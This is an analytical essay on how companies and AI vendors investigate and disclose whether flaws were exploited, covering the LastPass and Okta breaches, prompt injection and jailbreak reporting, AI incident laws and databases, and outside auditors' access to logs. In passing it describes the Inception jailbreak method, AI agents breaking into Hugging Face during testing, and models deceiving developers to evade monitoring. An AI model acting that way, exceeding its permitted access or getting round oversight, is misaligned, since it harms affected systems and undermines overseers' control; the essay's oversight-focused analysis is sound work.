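LastPass already knew its evidence about the first incident was incomplete. The intruder had covered their tracks, and a scheduled operating system upgrade had coincided with the attack, so investigators couldn't establish how far the intrusion went. The company believed the stolen key was safe because it was encrypted and only four senior employees held the decryption key. By September 15, the attacker had got the decryption key from one of the four.

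Amazon's logs recorded the copying, so the missing evidence still existed, unlike in many AI cases. But the September statement relied on an investigation of the development environment, and that investigation apparently covered almost none of the evidence relevant to the question customers cared about.

The alerts that led LastPass to the second incident came only on October 15 and 22, when the attacker tried something unusual in the Amazon account. They went to a mailing list that included just one LastPass employee, and the security team didn't hear about them until November 2. LastPass concluded on November 27 that someone had probably accessed customer data, and it notified the ICO three days later. The ICO later fined LastPass £1,228,283 for weak security over the theft, which affected about 1.6 million UK customers. The decision does not list the September statement as an infringement.

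An AI vendor can make the same kind of mistake by investigating only the version of an attack that a researcher reported. The vendor could accurately say it has "no evidence that this jailbreak was exploited" while other users are getting the same results with differently worded prompts.

### Okta: the report with the filters on

Okta makes login software for more than 18,000 corporate customers. On October 20, 2023, it disclosed that an intruder had used a stolen credential to get into its customer support system. In *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023), the company's security chief told customers who had not heard from Okta that there was "no impact to your Okta environment or your support tickets".

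On November 3, Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, said that the intruder had accessed files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of the total. Bradbury also described two problems with Okta's search of its logs:

- For 14 days, investigators looked for the wrong kind of log entry. The system records one type of event when someone opens a file through a support case, and a different type when someone goes straight to the Files tab, as the intruder did. Okta found the right entries only after a customer, BeyondTrust, supplied an internet address that the intruder had used.
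- The logs Okta first searched lacked the final hours of the intrusion because of a delay in delivery. When Okta ran the query again, it found more stolen files.

Okta corrected both mistakes before it gave the figure of 134, but a third mistake remained. On November 29, it announced that the intruder had also downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) says this included nearly all customers, except some on separate systems, such as certain US government customers. The report contained no passwords, and for 99.6% of the people in it, the only contact details were a name and an email address, according to SC Media's *All Okta customer support users exposed in October breach, company discloses*. KrebsOnSecurity puts this share at nearly 97%.

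Okta's investigators knew about the report and had generated their own copy to see what it contained. But the intruder had removed the report's standard filters, so the stolen version was much longer. Duo's *Okta Says Breach Affected All Support Customers* quotes Bradbury explaining that Okta noticed its error when it recreated the reports by hand and found that the intruder's file was larger.

Okta did not withdraw its count of 134 customers whose files the intruder had accessed, but it had wrongly treated them as the only customers affected. It had a record of the download, so its coverage looked complete, but it had misjudged what the download contained. The same could happen to an AI vendor whose log records that an assistant searched a mailbox but not what the search returned. If investigators repeat the search after the user has deleted some emails, they will get a shorter list than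 the attacker did. Comparing the size of the two results, as Okta eventually did, is an easy way to catch this.

Okta later hired the forensic firm Stroz Friedberg, which found no evidence of further malicious activity. Okta made the firm's report available to customers and partners.

### Which AI flaws can cause a data breach?

If a planted email makes an AI assistant send someone's mail or files to a stranger, this is normally a personal data breach under the GDPR, because almost any mailbox contains personal data. When a business uses the assistant, the duty to notify the regulator usually falls on that business, as the "controller" that decides how the data is used. The AI vendor is typically a "processor" acting on the controller's behalf. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification* (2022) explains that processors must notify the controller of any breach. HIPAA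 similarly requires a company that handles patient data for a hospital to notify the hospital. In both cases, the customer has to judge the risk but may need the vendor's logs to do so.

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR presumes that somebody exploited a flaw merely because it existed. HIPAA presumes a breach only once someone has accessed, used or disclosed data in a way the rules don't permit, and a GDPR breach requires a security failure that led to the loss, change or exposure of data. When Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak, its customers learned that an attacker could have read their data, but not that anyone had tried. HIPAA's presumption helps settle what an intruder took after getting in, whereas "not exploited in the wild" is a claim that nobody got in.

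A customer could still find evidence that triggers these laws. If its logs show that Copilot read a planted email and then opened the payroll file, there was probably unauthorised access, even if the customer can't tell whether the data reached the attacker. A US hospital in that position would have to presume a breach of its patients' data, and a European company would have to consider the worse scenario.

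A jailbreak that produces instructions for making a poison is usually not a personal data breach, because it exposes nobody's personal data. No presumption applies, and breach law doesn't entitle anyone to a notice. Exceptions include jailbreaks that make a model reveal memorised contact details. If someone uses a jailbroken model to break into a hospital, the hospital may have to notify its patients, but any duty on the AI vendor to tell anyone would have to come from rules written for AI, not from breach law.

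### Should vendors have to presume exploitation?

Lawmakers could extend the presumption to AI flaws, requiring a vendor to treat a flaw as exploited unless it could show that exploitation was unlikely. The main argument is that the vendor controls the records. At present, a vendor may have nothing to report because its logs are poor. Under the presumption, gaps in the logs would count against the vendor, giving it a reason to fill them.

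The three cases partly support this argument. DPP, LastPass and Okta each had gaps in what they had recorded or searched, and their first conclusions were too reassuring. But these cases are well known because the companies turned out to be wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often first statements are correct.

The first objection is that a presumption could produce too many notices. Suppose a vendor fixes 100 prompt injection flaws a year in an assistant that 10,000 companies use, and attackers exploited five of those flaws, each against one company. If the vendor couldn't rebut the presumption for any of the 100 flaws, it would send a million notices, and only five would reach a real victim. After a few months, hardly anybody would read them. Ordinary breach law limits this problem by requiring some sign of unauthorised access first.

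A presumption would also push vendors to keep more user data, since they would need records to rebut it. That conflicts with the GDPR's limits on storage and with the wishes of customers who negotiated zero data retention. A vendor that honoured such a contract would have no conversations to search, so it would have to presume exploitation for those customers.

For jailbreaks, it isn't clear whom the vendor would notify. If a jailbreak helps someone plan a poisoning or a break-in, the vendor doesn't know who the victim will be, and there may never be one. People would also learn very little from the presumption, since some user has probably got past the safeguards of any popular model.

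A narrower presumption could avoid some of these problems for prompt injection. It could apply only where there is a sign of an attempt, such as a planted email in a customer's mailbox, and the vendor would notify only that customer. If each of the 100 flaws produced such signs at 20 companies, the vendor would send 2,000 notices. If the five victims were among those companies, one notice in 400 would reach a real victim, instead of one in 200,000. However, this version would not cover attacks that left no sign, or whose signs the vendor had already deleted.

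For jailbreaks, lawmakers could apply the burden of proof to the vendor's public statement instead of to notices. A vendor that had deleted most of the relevant conversations would then have to say that it had little left to search whenever it announced that it had found no evidence of exploitation.

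## What do AI incident rules and databases record?

Breach notification law covers few jailbreaks, because most of them expose nobody's personal data. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written separate rules requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. These rules mostly apply after grave harm, and none requires a developer to report a search that found no exploitation. Several organisations also run databases of AI incidents and flaws, which mostly contain news stories and researchers' demonstrations.

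### Who must report what

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
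| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Tied to high-risk systems, whose rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | A "serious incident" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authorities |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Published in July 2025, voluntary to sign | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |
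| Anthropic's commitments to the US government | Announced June 30, 2026, voluntary | "Significant" jailbreaks or misuse patterns | None, but Anthropic promises to act "quickly" | "Appropriate government counterparts" |

In both states, a developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The public will see little of this. California and New York both exempt the reports from their public records laws. Each state will send its governor and legislature a yearly summary with anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. The EU rules don't require anyone to publish individual reports, and Anthropic hasn't promised to publish its notifications.

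### California's four triggers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
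- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

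Suppose a hacker uses a jailbreak to get help breaking into a hospital, and a patient dies because the computers are down. The developer would probably not have to report this. One death is far below the threshold, nobody stole the weights, and the model was doing what its user wanted. Even an attack that caused $2 billion in damage might not qualify if the hacker directed every step, because the definition covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

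California's law is stricter in one respect than the test Anthropic applied to Fable 5. Anthropic discounts help that an attacker could have got from other AI models. The law excludes information that is already public in much the same form, but only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't dismiss instructions for making a weapon just because another company's model would also have supplied them.

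California's SB 53 had its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The state and the public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. Later that month, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

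When California publishes its first totals, a low number won't be evidence that little happened in 2026, because the totals don't have to include the year's best-known AI break-in.

### What starts the clock in New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the act with California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with the frontier AI law Illinois has enacted.

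The California and New York rules differ mainly in when the deadline begins. In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has, whichever comes first, so a developer with strong evidence can't delay its report by putting off the conclusion.

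But a developer that never opens its logs may not learn any such facts. Neither state's reporting section contains a rule like HIPAA's "reasonable diligence" rule. New York could add one, since the new office may consider further reporting requirements, including for information after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

### Serious incidents in the EU

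The EU AI Act sets a much lower bar for harm, which the hospital patient's death would meet. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for most other cases. Article 73 has little to apply to yet because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Once those rules take effect, it still won't cover most chatbots and coding assistants.

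The code of practice is more relevant to jailbreaks, because it covers the models themselves. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. That duty has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission can enforce it from August 2026. The code sets out how signatories will comply. Its deadlines match Article 73's, plus a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights.

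A break-in like the one at Hugging Face appears to require a report within five days under the code, if the code covers models that their developers are still testing. The same event could therefore require a report in the EU but not in California, where OpenAI is based.

### Flaws that nobody is known to have used

Under the California and EU rules, a developer that knows of a serious jailbreak but not of any harm generally doesn't have to report it. California's fourth trigger is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, but it covers a model that deceives its developer, whereas a jailbreak involves a user tricking the model. The RAISE Act probably has the same result, since its amendments follow California's law. The EU code mentions near misses, but as something to include in a report about a serious incident that has already happened.

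Anthropic's commitments, made when the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the exception. Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns and notify the government about them. The "or" means that the promise covers a significant jailbreak even if nobody has used it. Anthropic also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response for independent testing, and to show the government its threat reports before publication.

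However, Anthropic decides what is significant, and it regarded the Amazon technique that led to the export controls as minor. If it applied the same standard again, Anthropic might not tell the government about the next such technique. The commitments also do not specify whether a notification has to mention a search of past usage.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to share information with each other about exploitable flaws, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and worrying capabilities. Unlike the state laws, the agreement covers flaws with no known exploitation. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that details of how members use the agreement are unclear. Outsiders can't see what members share.

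The rules don't cover a danger until somebody gets hurt. A duty to report every jailbreak would flood the authorities, because researchers find so many. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and the reporting of near misses. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before an attacker does is a kind of near miss. A state could let developers report such cases voluntarily and require reports only for harm.

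### Can anyone test the "no"?

As under the Cyber Resilience Act, a developer that finds no incident sends no report, so Cal OES can't tell whether the developer searched thoroughly or didn't search at all.

Supporters and critics of SB 53 disagree about how much verification it offers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the law trusts companies to manage risk and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The critics seem right when the claim is that a vulnerability was never exploited. Even the Carnegie report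 concludes that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Outsiders can challenge a developer when they can compare its conduct with something it has published. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards required by its published safety framework (Fortune, 2026). Nobody outside OpenAI could make a similar comparison for a claim about its logs.

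The public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review those from the public. The law also protects employees who handle critical safety risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to public safety. This protection could matter a great deal, because an employee may know that nobody looked for exploitation before the developer said there was none.

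California's ban on misleading statements may be the strongest legal check on a developer's denial that a vulnerability was exploited. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Suppose a developer announced, without having checked, that nobody had used a bioweapons jailbreak. The attorney general could argue that this was misleading and seek up to $1 million from a large developer. The developer could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Reasonableness would be hard to show if the developer hadn't checked. But only the attorney general can sue, and the ban wouldn't normally cover a denial that a vulnerability was used to steal email, because that doesn't concern catastrophic risk.

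European regulators have broader powers because they can demand documents and information from providers. The code of practice also comes closest to requiring companies to look for incidents. Signatories are to consider sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents. Jailbreaks in private chats rarely appear in these sources.

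California may go further. On November 18, 2026, the Governor announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and make independent safety testing mandatory (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Two related bills are already law. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. If the recommendations pass, an outsider would have a legal role in checking a developer's safety work, though it isn't clear that this would extend to searches of past usage.

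### Who fills the databases

Confidential reports don't help a customer who wants to know today whether anyone has exploited a flaw. The customer can search a database, but the meaning of an empty result depends on how the database gets its entries.

| Database | Where entries come from | Evidence required | Does an entry record exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Journalists, users and researchers submit reports, which editors review | A public account of the event, usually a news story | No separate field, since an entry is itself an allegation of harm or near harm |
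| OECD's AI incidents monitor | Software collects and sorts news stories | News coverage | No, but it separates incidents from hazards |
| AVID | CVE records, scanner results and reports from researchers | Anything from one example to a statistical test | No such column in its list |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organisations and individuals submit their own incidents | The submitter's account | MITRE's related public case studies are labelled "incident" or "exercise" |

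The OECD uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This usefully separates danger from harm, but the OECD's monitor includes only events that journalists have covered.

AVID collects evidence that a flaw exists. AVID's *Database* distinguishes a report, which describes one occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure mode. AVID grades reports by how quantitative their evidence is. An "issue" is based on one or a few examples, an "advisory" on several incidents, a "measurement" on data and a metric, and a "detection" on a measurement that crosses a critical threshold or passes a statistical test. A jailbreak can get the top grade even if no one outside a laboratory has used it.

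The first 58 entries for 2026 are advisories about flaws with CVE numbers, mostly in software for building AI applications. The next 66 are jailbreaks and prompt injections, with names like "Haiku of Love" and "Fashion Design Recipe". Then there is a long run of results from an automated scanner that tried different kinds of attack on one model, Kimi-K2. Each entry gives a report number, a description, a type and a date.

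One of the 58 advisories concerns CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow that CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws in May 2025. AVID's list does not distinguish it from the other entries. A reader who wants to know whether attackers used it has to check CISA's catalogue, and most of the 66 jailbreaks and injections have no CVE number to look up.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, comes closest to recording exploitation. It maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, whose case studies are labelled to distinguish real attacks from demonstrations. Its AI Incident Sharing scheme, launched in 2024, lets organisations describe attacks on their own systems and receive anonymised information about others. Companies may admit more in confidence than to a journalist, so the scheme could reveal attacks that the press never reports.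 But outsiders can't see what members tell each other, so an attack that is missing from MITRE's public records may still have been shared privately.

### Why press reports can't support a negative

An exploited flaw appears in a database built on news only if someone notices the attack and makes it public, a journalist mentions the AI system, and the database includes the story.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a victim has a 30% chance of noticing an attack, a victim who notices has a 20% chance of going public, a journalist then has a 50% chance of connecting the attack with the AI system, and the database includes 80% of such stories. The chance that a single attack ends up as an entry is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 2.4%. If you thought there was a 20% chance that somebody had exploited the flaw, finding no entry would lower it only to 19.6%. Even if each of the four chances were 70%,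 the database would still miss about three attacks in four.

Publicity affects which AI incidents are recorded. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) extracted 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering the period to December 2024. They could link 320 of these to 47 of the 264 AI vendors whose disclosure policies they were studying. The lack of linked incidents for the other 217 vendors does not show that their products were never exploited. OpenAI alone accounted for about a fifth of all references to companies, surely in part because it is so well known.

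The incidents are also skewed by subject, with discrimination and toxic content making up 26% and misinformation 15%. Piao and colleagues warn that the database may over-represent misinformation because people create it to attract attention. They add that security flaws may not become public quickly, because vendors fix them quietly or attackers remain undetected.

When a vendor cites the lack of a database entry as evidence that a flaw was never exploited, the entry might be missing because of the vendor's own denial. If journalists ask the vendor whether anyone exploited the flaw and it says no, they have no incident to write about, and the database gets no entry. The vendor then appears to have independent support for its denial.

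### Which flaws vendors agree to hear about

Since databases and incident reports miss so much, outsiders often rely on what researchers tell vendors. But many vendors don't want reports of jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues drew their sample of vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They found 168 policy documents, and 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws. They counted the types of flaw that these vendors explicitly accepted or excluded.

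| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that they could describe as ordinary security problems, such as a stranger reading a customer's data. This favours indirect prompt injections over jailbreaks. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be infeasible. OpenAI wrote that model security issues are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", so they don't suit a bug bounty, which pays researchers for reports.

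These are reasonable grounds for not paying for every jailbreak. But excluding jailbreaks makes "nobody has reported any to us" even weaker evidence that none was exploited. The effect is smaller where the vendor accepts reports another way, as eight vendors, including OpenAI, did by directing reports about AI to a separate channel without rewards.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation together made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The study's policy data ends in August 2025, so it doesn't include newer programmes such as Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

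### Two jailbreaks and one reply

In spring 2025, CERT/CC asked several vendors about the same two jailbreaks. The first, called Inception, gets a model to imagine a fictional scene, then a second scene inside it where the model's safeguards don't apply. In the second, the user asks the model how it should *not* answer a request, then alternates between forbidden and normal questions.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) lists eight services affected by the Inception jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The second jailbreak affected seven of the eight. Almost identical wording worked on all of them, which suggests a shared weakness in the models.

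CERT/CC notified five vendors on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published the note on April 25. The note has a separate entry for each of the seven vendors. Six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X, have the status "unknown" and the remark that CERT/CC had not received a statement. Elsewhere in the note, CERT/CC writes that "various affected vendors" provided statements and changed their services, which is hard to reconcile with those six entries. Some vendors may have replied informally, but a reader can't tell which ones or what they said.

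Only DeepSeek has a statement in the note. It said that the "system prompt" and "internal parameters" in the researcher's example were hallucinations, so no real information had leaked. It therefore considered the technique "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability".

DeepSeek may well have been right that nothing leaked. But it conceded that Inception was a jailbreak, and the note lists DeepSeek among the services on which the technique worked. Its status is still "not affected", because it rejected the word "vulnerability". Someone who looked only at the status would conclude that DeepSeek's model had resisted the attack.

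The status field has no option for recording whether a vulnerability was exploited. CERT/CC wrote that a motivated attacker "could exploit" the jailbreaks, which describes a possibility, and neither the note nor DeepSeek's reply mentions a search for past use. A vendor could answer CERT/CC in full without saying whether it had checked its logs.

### A severity scale without a place for use

In summer 2026, Anthropic proposed a common way of rating jailbreaks, partly so that developers and governments could discuss them in the same terms. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic bases the rating on four axes:

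- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. A jailbreak that mainly helps novices scores lower than one that speeds up experts.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works for only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
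- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets zero.

If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the rater adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic can't lower this level but can raise it, for example if it has no quick fix or the jailbreak could be combined with other known ones.

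None of the four axes records whether anyone has used the jailbreak. Two jailbreaks with the same score on every axis get the same provisional level, even if only the researchers who found the first have tried it and a criminal group has used the second to break into ten companies. The scale is closer to a CVSS base score than to the separate value in CVSS 4.0 for flaws that have been "attacked".

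Real-world use of a jailbreak could still affect its final level. Evidence that criminals had it might raise its discoverability score, and Anthropic's list of reasons for raising a level is open-ended. When Anthropic first outlined the scale, its example of the most severe class was a jailbreak "being used to actively cause a devastating impact" on power grids or banks, so the company evidently thinks use matters, at least in an emergency. But a reader who sees only "CJS-3" can't tell whether the jailbreak is a serious one that nobody has used or a moderate one that Anthropic upgraded after an attack.

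The rating can also change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been serious because, in the example, no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding what to fix next, but if Anthropic found a past attack in old records, it could rate the jailbreak behind it "informational".

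## What access would an outside checker need?

A customer can't tell from a severity rating whether the vendor looked for past attacks. If a vendor says it searched its logs and found no attacks, someone outside the company has to check the search. How much they can confirm depends on what the vendor lets them see.

### Five levels of access

Suppose a vendor announces that it searched every conversation from March to May for a jailbreak and found no exploitation. The claim could be false because nobody ran the search, or because the search left out one of the vendor's services. The search might have missed reworded versions of the jailbreak, or a reviewer might have dismissed a real attack as a false alarm. The vendor might also have deleted the conversation containing the attack, or never logged it.

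In the table, each level of access includes the ones above it.

| Access | What it can catch | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the vendor's report | Contradictions, and claims that clash with public facts | Anything the report leaves out |
| Interviewing staff | A search that never happened, or that covered less than the report implies | Mistakes that nobody at the company knows about |
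| Seeing selected records | Real attacks that reviewers dismissed, if the selection includes them | Attacks in all the other records |
| Running queries on the full store | A search that was too narrow or too weak | Attacks that left no surviving record |
| Verifying that the store is complete | Missing, deleted or edited records | Attacks that neither the vendor nor the checker can recognise |

An early example of the second level is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique by Anthropic's staff and some sample data. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's verdict would depend on. It followed up in writing and on calls, asking,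 for instance, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR agreed that the risk was low, but an earlier version of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

A checker could ask engineers similar questions about a claim of no exploitation, such as which services they searched, how they know what the search misses, and whether anyone on the team disagreed with the conclusion. When asked, an engineer who would never have written to a journalist may mention that the search skipped a service. But an honest engineer can be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic's staff would probably have told an interviewer that they had reviewed every test run with internet access, because they believed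 they had.

### Who chooses the records?

Suppose a search flagged 1,000 conversations, and reviewers wrongly dismissed ten real attacks among them. If the vendor picks 100 of the 1,000 for the checker to read, it can pick 100 harmless ones. A checker who picks 100 at random has about a 65% chance of getting at least one of the ten attacks.

Even an honest vendor can fail to provide data that a checker needs. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's premises, the first set of transcripts they received left out most of the agents involved. They had planned to spend two days there, but the data had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They write that OpenAI also defined the period in scope as July 7 to 13, although the header of their report gives June 26 to July 13. In an investigation of past exploitation, a vendor that sets the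 dates also sets the exposure window, so a checker could miss an attack from the week before.

A developer can find its own mistakes while gathering records for an outside checker, before the checker reads anything. Anthropic found the transcripts of its fourth incident only because its staff were collecting files for METR.

With access to the full store, checkers can design their own search. They can try other wordings of the jailbreak, include services that the vendor forgot, and list every session that contacted a suspicious address. Running the old model would also help, because it would show which rewordings worked at the time, and so which ones to search for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR thinks outside investigators need after a serious incident of model misbehaviour: the ability to run the models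 involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and classifiers to run over training data. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had shut it off.

### Who was reading the network logs?

Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic some of the right questions. Casar led a group of members of Congress who wrote to the company on August 10 about its first three incidents, and Anthropic replied two weeks later. On September 2, Casar (2026) wrote again, calling the reply insufficient and repeating questions that Anthropic had not fully answered:

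- What time period, models and types of test did the 141,006 runs cover?
- Could Anthropic now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones?
- Did anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner Irregular notice unusual activity before July 23, such as unexpected outbound traffic?
- Did anyone collect network logs of the test environments, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them?

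The answer to the question about other incidents turned out to be no. With a full account of what the 141,006 runs covered, someone might have found out why by comparing it with a list of all the tests and asking about the missing ones.

The question about network logs is the most useful because those logs come from a different system than the transcripts. If the network log shows a connection at 3 a.m. and no transcript accounts for it, a transcript is missing. This check works even when a model's own account of its actions is unreliable. If nobody was responsible for reviewing the network logs, the lack of an alarm means very little. Customers of an AI assistant that reads their email could likewise ask whether the vendor records which addresses the assistant contacts, and who reviews that record.

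Casar also wanted the logs themselves, which Anthropic had not released. The letter says that without them, the company's assurance that its production safeguards would have prevented the incidents is "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate".

### The agreements of 2026

Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate. In its assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic says the agreement runs for eight weeks, the two sides can extend it, and it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which is better than being limited to a window the vendor chose. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with METR, so they can answer honestly without worrying about breaking their contracts.

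METR's list of publications included no findings from this investigation as of November 23. This is only weak evidence that METR had published none, because the list also omits its report on the Hugging Face break-in.

Several other agreements put outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026:

| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks, from August | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
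| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, announced in October | Risk assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team for six weeks | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the October arrangement with METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

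OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access as well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

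Anyone checking a vendor's logs would benefit from permission to publicly describe the conditions and limits of their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo's agreement includes this permission, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Less than three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo won't be able to reach a definite finding. If Apollo couldn't discuss its access, readers of an inconclusive report might assume that it had looked everywhere and found nothing.

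OpenAI describes its programme as an evaluation of alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, and METR's incident investigation deals with Anthropic's own tests. As announced, none of this work is a search of customers' conversations for past attacks. Even a checker with employee-like access may not be able to read those conversations, because most employees may not be able to either. Anthropic says it has cut the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold customer data.

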